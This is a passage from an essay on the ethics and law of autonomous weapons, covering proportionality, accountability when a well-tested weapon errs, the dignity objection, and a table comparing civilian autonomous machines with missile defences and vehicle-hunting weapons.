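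A target's military value also changes during a war. Schmitt and Thurnher note that destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings more advantage than destroying one far from the front. They therefore expect that, for the immediate future, people will make the actual decision by setting the weapon's limits and choosing where to send it. On this account, proportionality allows some autonomous weapons but makes an old authorisation harder to defend.

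Another objection is that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The ICRC holds that people remain accountable for the legality of their attacks, but its paper sets aside the difficulties of enforcing this. *Filling the Empty Box*, from the European Society of International Law, describes one such difficulty, which is that a war crime requires a guilty state of mind, and a court may find that nobody had one if the weapon behaved unpredictably.

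A good test record can widen this gap. If a commander launches a weapon that made no errors in 3,000 realistic trials and it destroys a school bus, a prosecutor will struggle to show that the commander intended or foresaw the strike. If the weapon had failed once in 20 trials, the prosecutor could argue that the launch was reckless. Testing helps establish whether the launch was reasonable, but however thorough it is, no person decided that this bus was a target. Schmitt and Thurnher consider it enough that a commander answers for the launch, which will not satisfy those who want someone to answer for each death.

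The objection from dignity would apply even to a weapon that never misidentified anyone. *Filling the Empty Box* presents it as the principle that only humans should make decisions affecting the life, physical integrity and property of people in armed conflict. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert as saying that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Al-Monitor (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line".

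A common reply to the dignity objection is that war already kills people without considering them as individuals. An artillery crew that shells a trench doesn't know who is in it. Defenders of the objection can answer that the crew chose that trench at that moment, whereas an autonomous weapon kills whoever matches a profile. But a commander who sends a weapon into one valley for ten minutes has also made a fairly specific choice, so the difference is one of degree. If the machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, heeding the objection also means that some civilians die whom the machine would have spared, and they have a claim to life too. People who hold that a death chosen by a machine is wrong in itself will accept some of those deaths, and no error rate can prove them wrong.

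The dignity objection is strongest against weapons aimed at people and much weaker against weapons that shoot down incoming missiles. A ban on all autonomous weapons therefore needs other arguments as well.

### Civilian robots and weapons compared

People sometimes defend autonomous weapons by pointing to machines that already act irreversibly without confirmation. The comparison depends on the kind of weapon:

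| | Orchard robot | Defibrillator | Driverless taxi | Missile defence | Weapon that hunts vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the error | The farmer | The patient | Passengers and people on the street | Friendly aircrews, and the people it defends | People in or near the wrong vehicle |
| Did they consent? | Yes | Usually unconscious, but the shock is for their benefit | Passengers did, pedestrians did not | Military crews accept some risk, civilians do not | No |
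| Is anyone deceiving the machine? | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Can people check the outcome? | Yes, by examining the wood | Usually, from the recorded heart rhythm | Usually, from logs and witnesses | Partly, from radar records and wreckage | Often not, if the enemy holds the area |
| What does inaction cost? | Sometimes another tree | The patient's life, within minutes | Little, once the car has stopped safely | Possibly many lives | Often a missed opportunity, sometimes friendly lives |

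Among weapons, the argument from urgency applies best to missile defences, because a missile, like ventricular fibrillation, may kill within minutes or seconds if nobody acts. A drone searching a road for trucks usually has no such deadline, so the argument does not apply to it unless the trucks are about to attack someone.

The argument that a machine makes fewer errors than a person applies only partly to weapons. A patient who accepts a small risk of a needless shock from a defibrillator gains a chance of survival. With a weapon, the attacker gains the advantage and strangers bear much of the risk. They might still prefer a machine to a less accurate soldier, but nobody has asked them, and the attacker's estimate of the error rate is usually the only one available.

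Staged deployment, in which a robot is given more freedom after a long record of confirmed decisions, is harder still to transfer to weapons. The farmer can check 1,500 diagnoses in a season and count the mistakes, but an army that destroys a truck in enemy territory may never learn who was driving it. If the army counts every strike it can't verify as a success, its record will look better the less it learns about whom it hit. In exercises at home it can know what each target really is, but the people playing the enemy may not think of the tricks a real enemy would use.

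A weapon's record in one setting also doesn't justify its use in another. The ICRC warns that police who used weapons designed to target people would probably break human rights law, which allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A threshold that a lawyer approved for the battlefield would be far too permissive for policing.

The civilian arguments for deferring apply to weapons more easily than the arguments for acting do. OSIRIS-REx could back away from Bennu, a starfish robot can take a photograph instead, and an uncrewed weapon can often let a doubtful target go. Deferring doesn't require a well-calibrated estimate, and it is useful even if the enemy is trying to deceive the weapon. The attacker loses some opportunities by deferring, and an army has to decide in advance to accept this.
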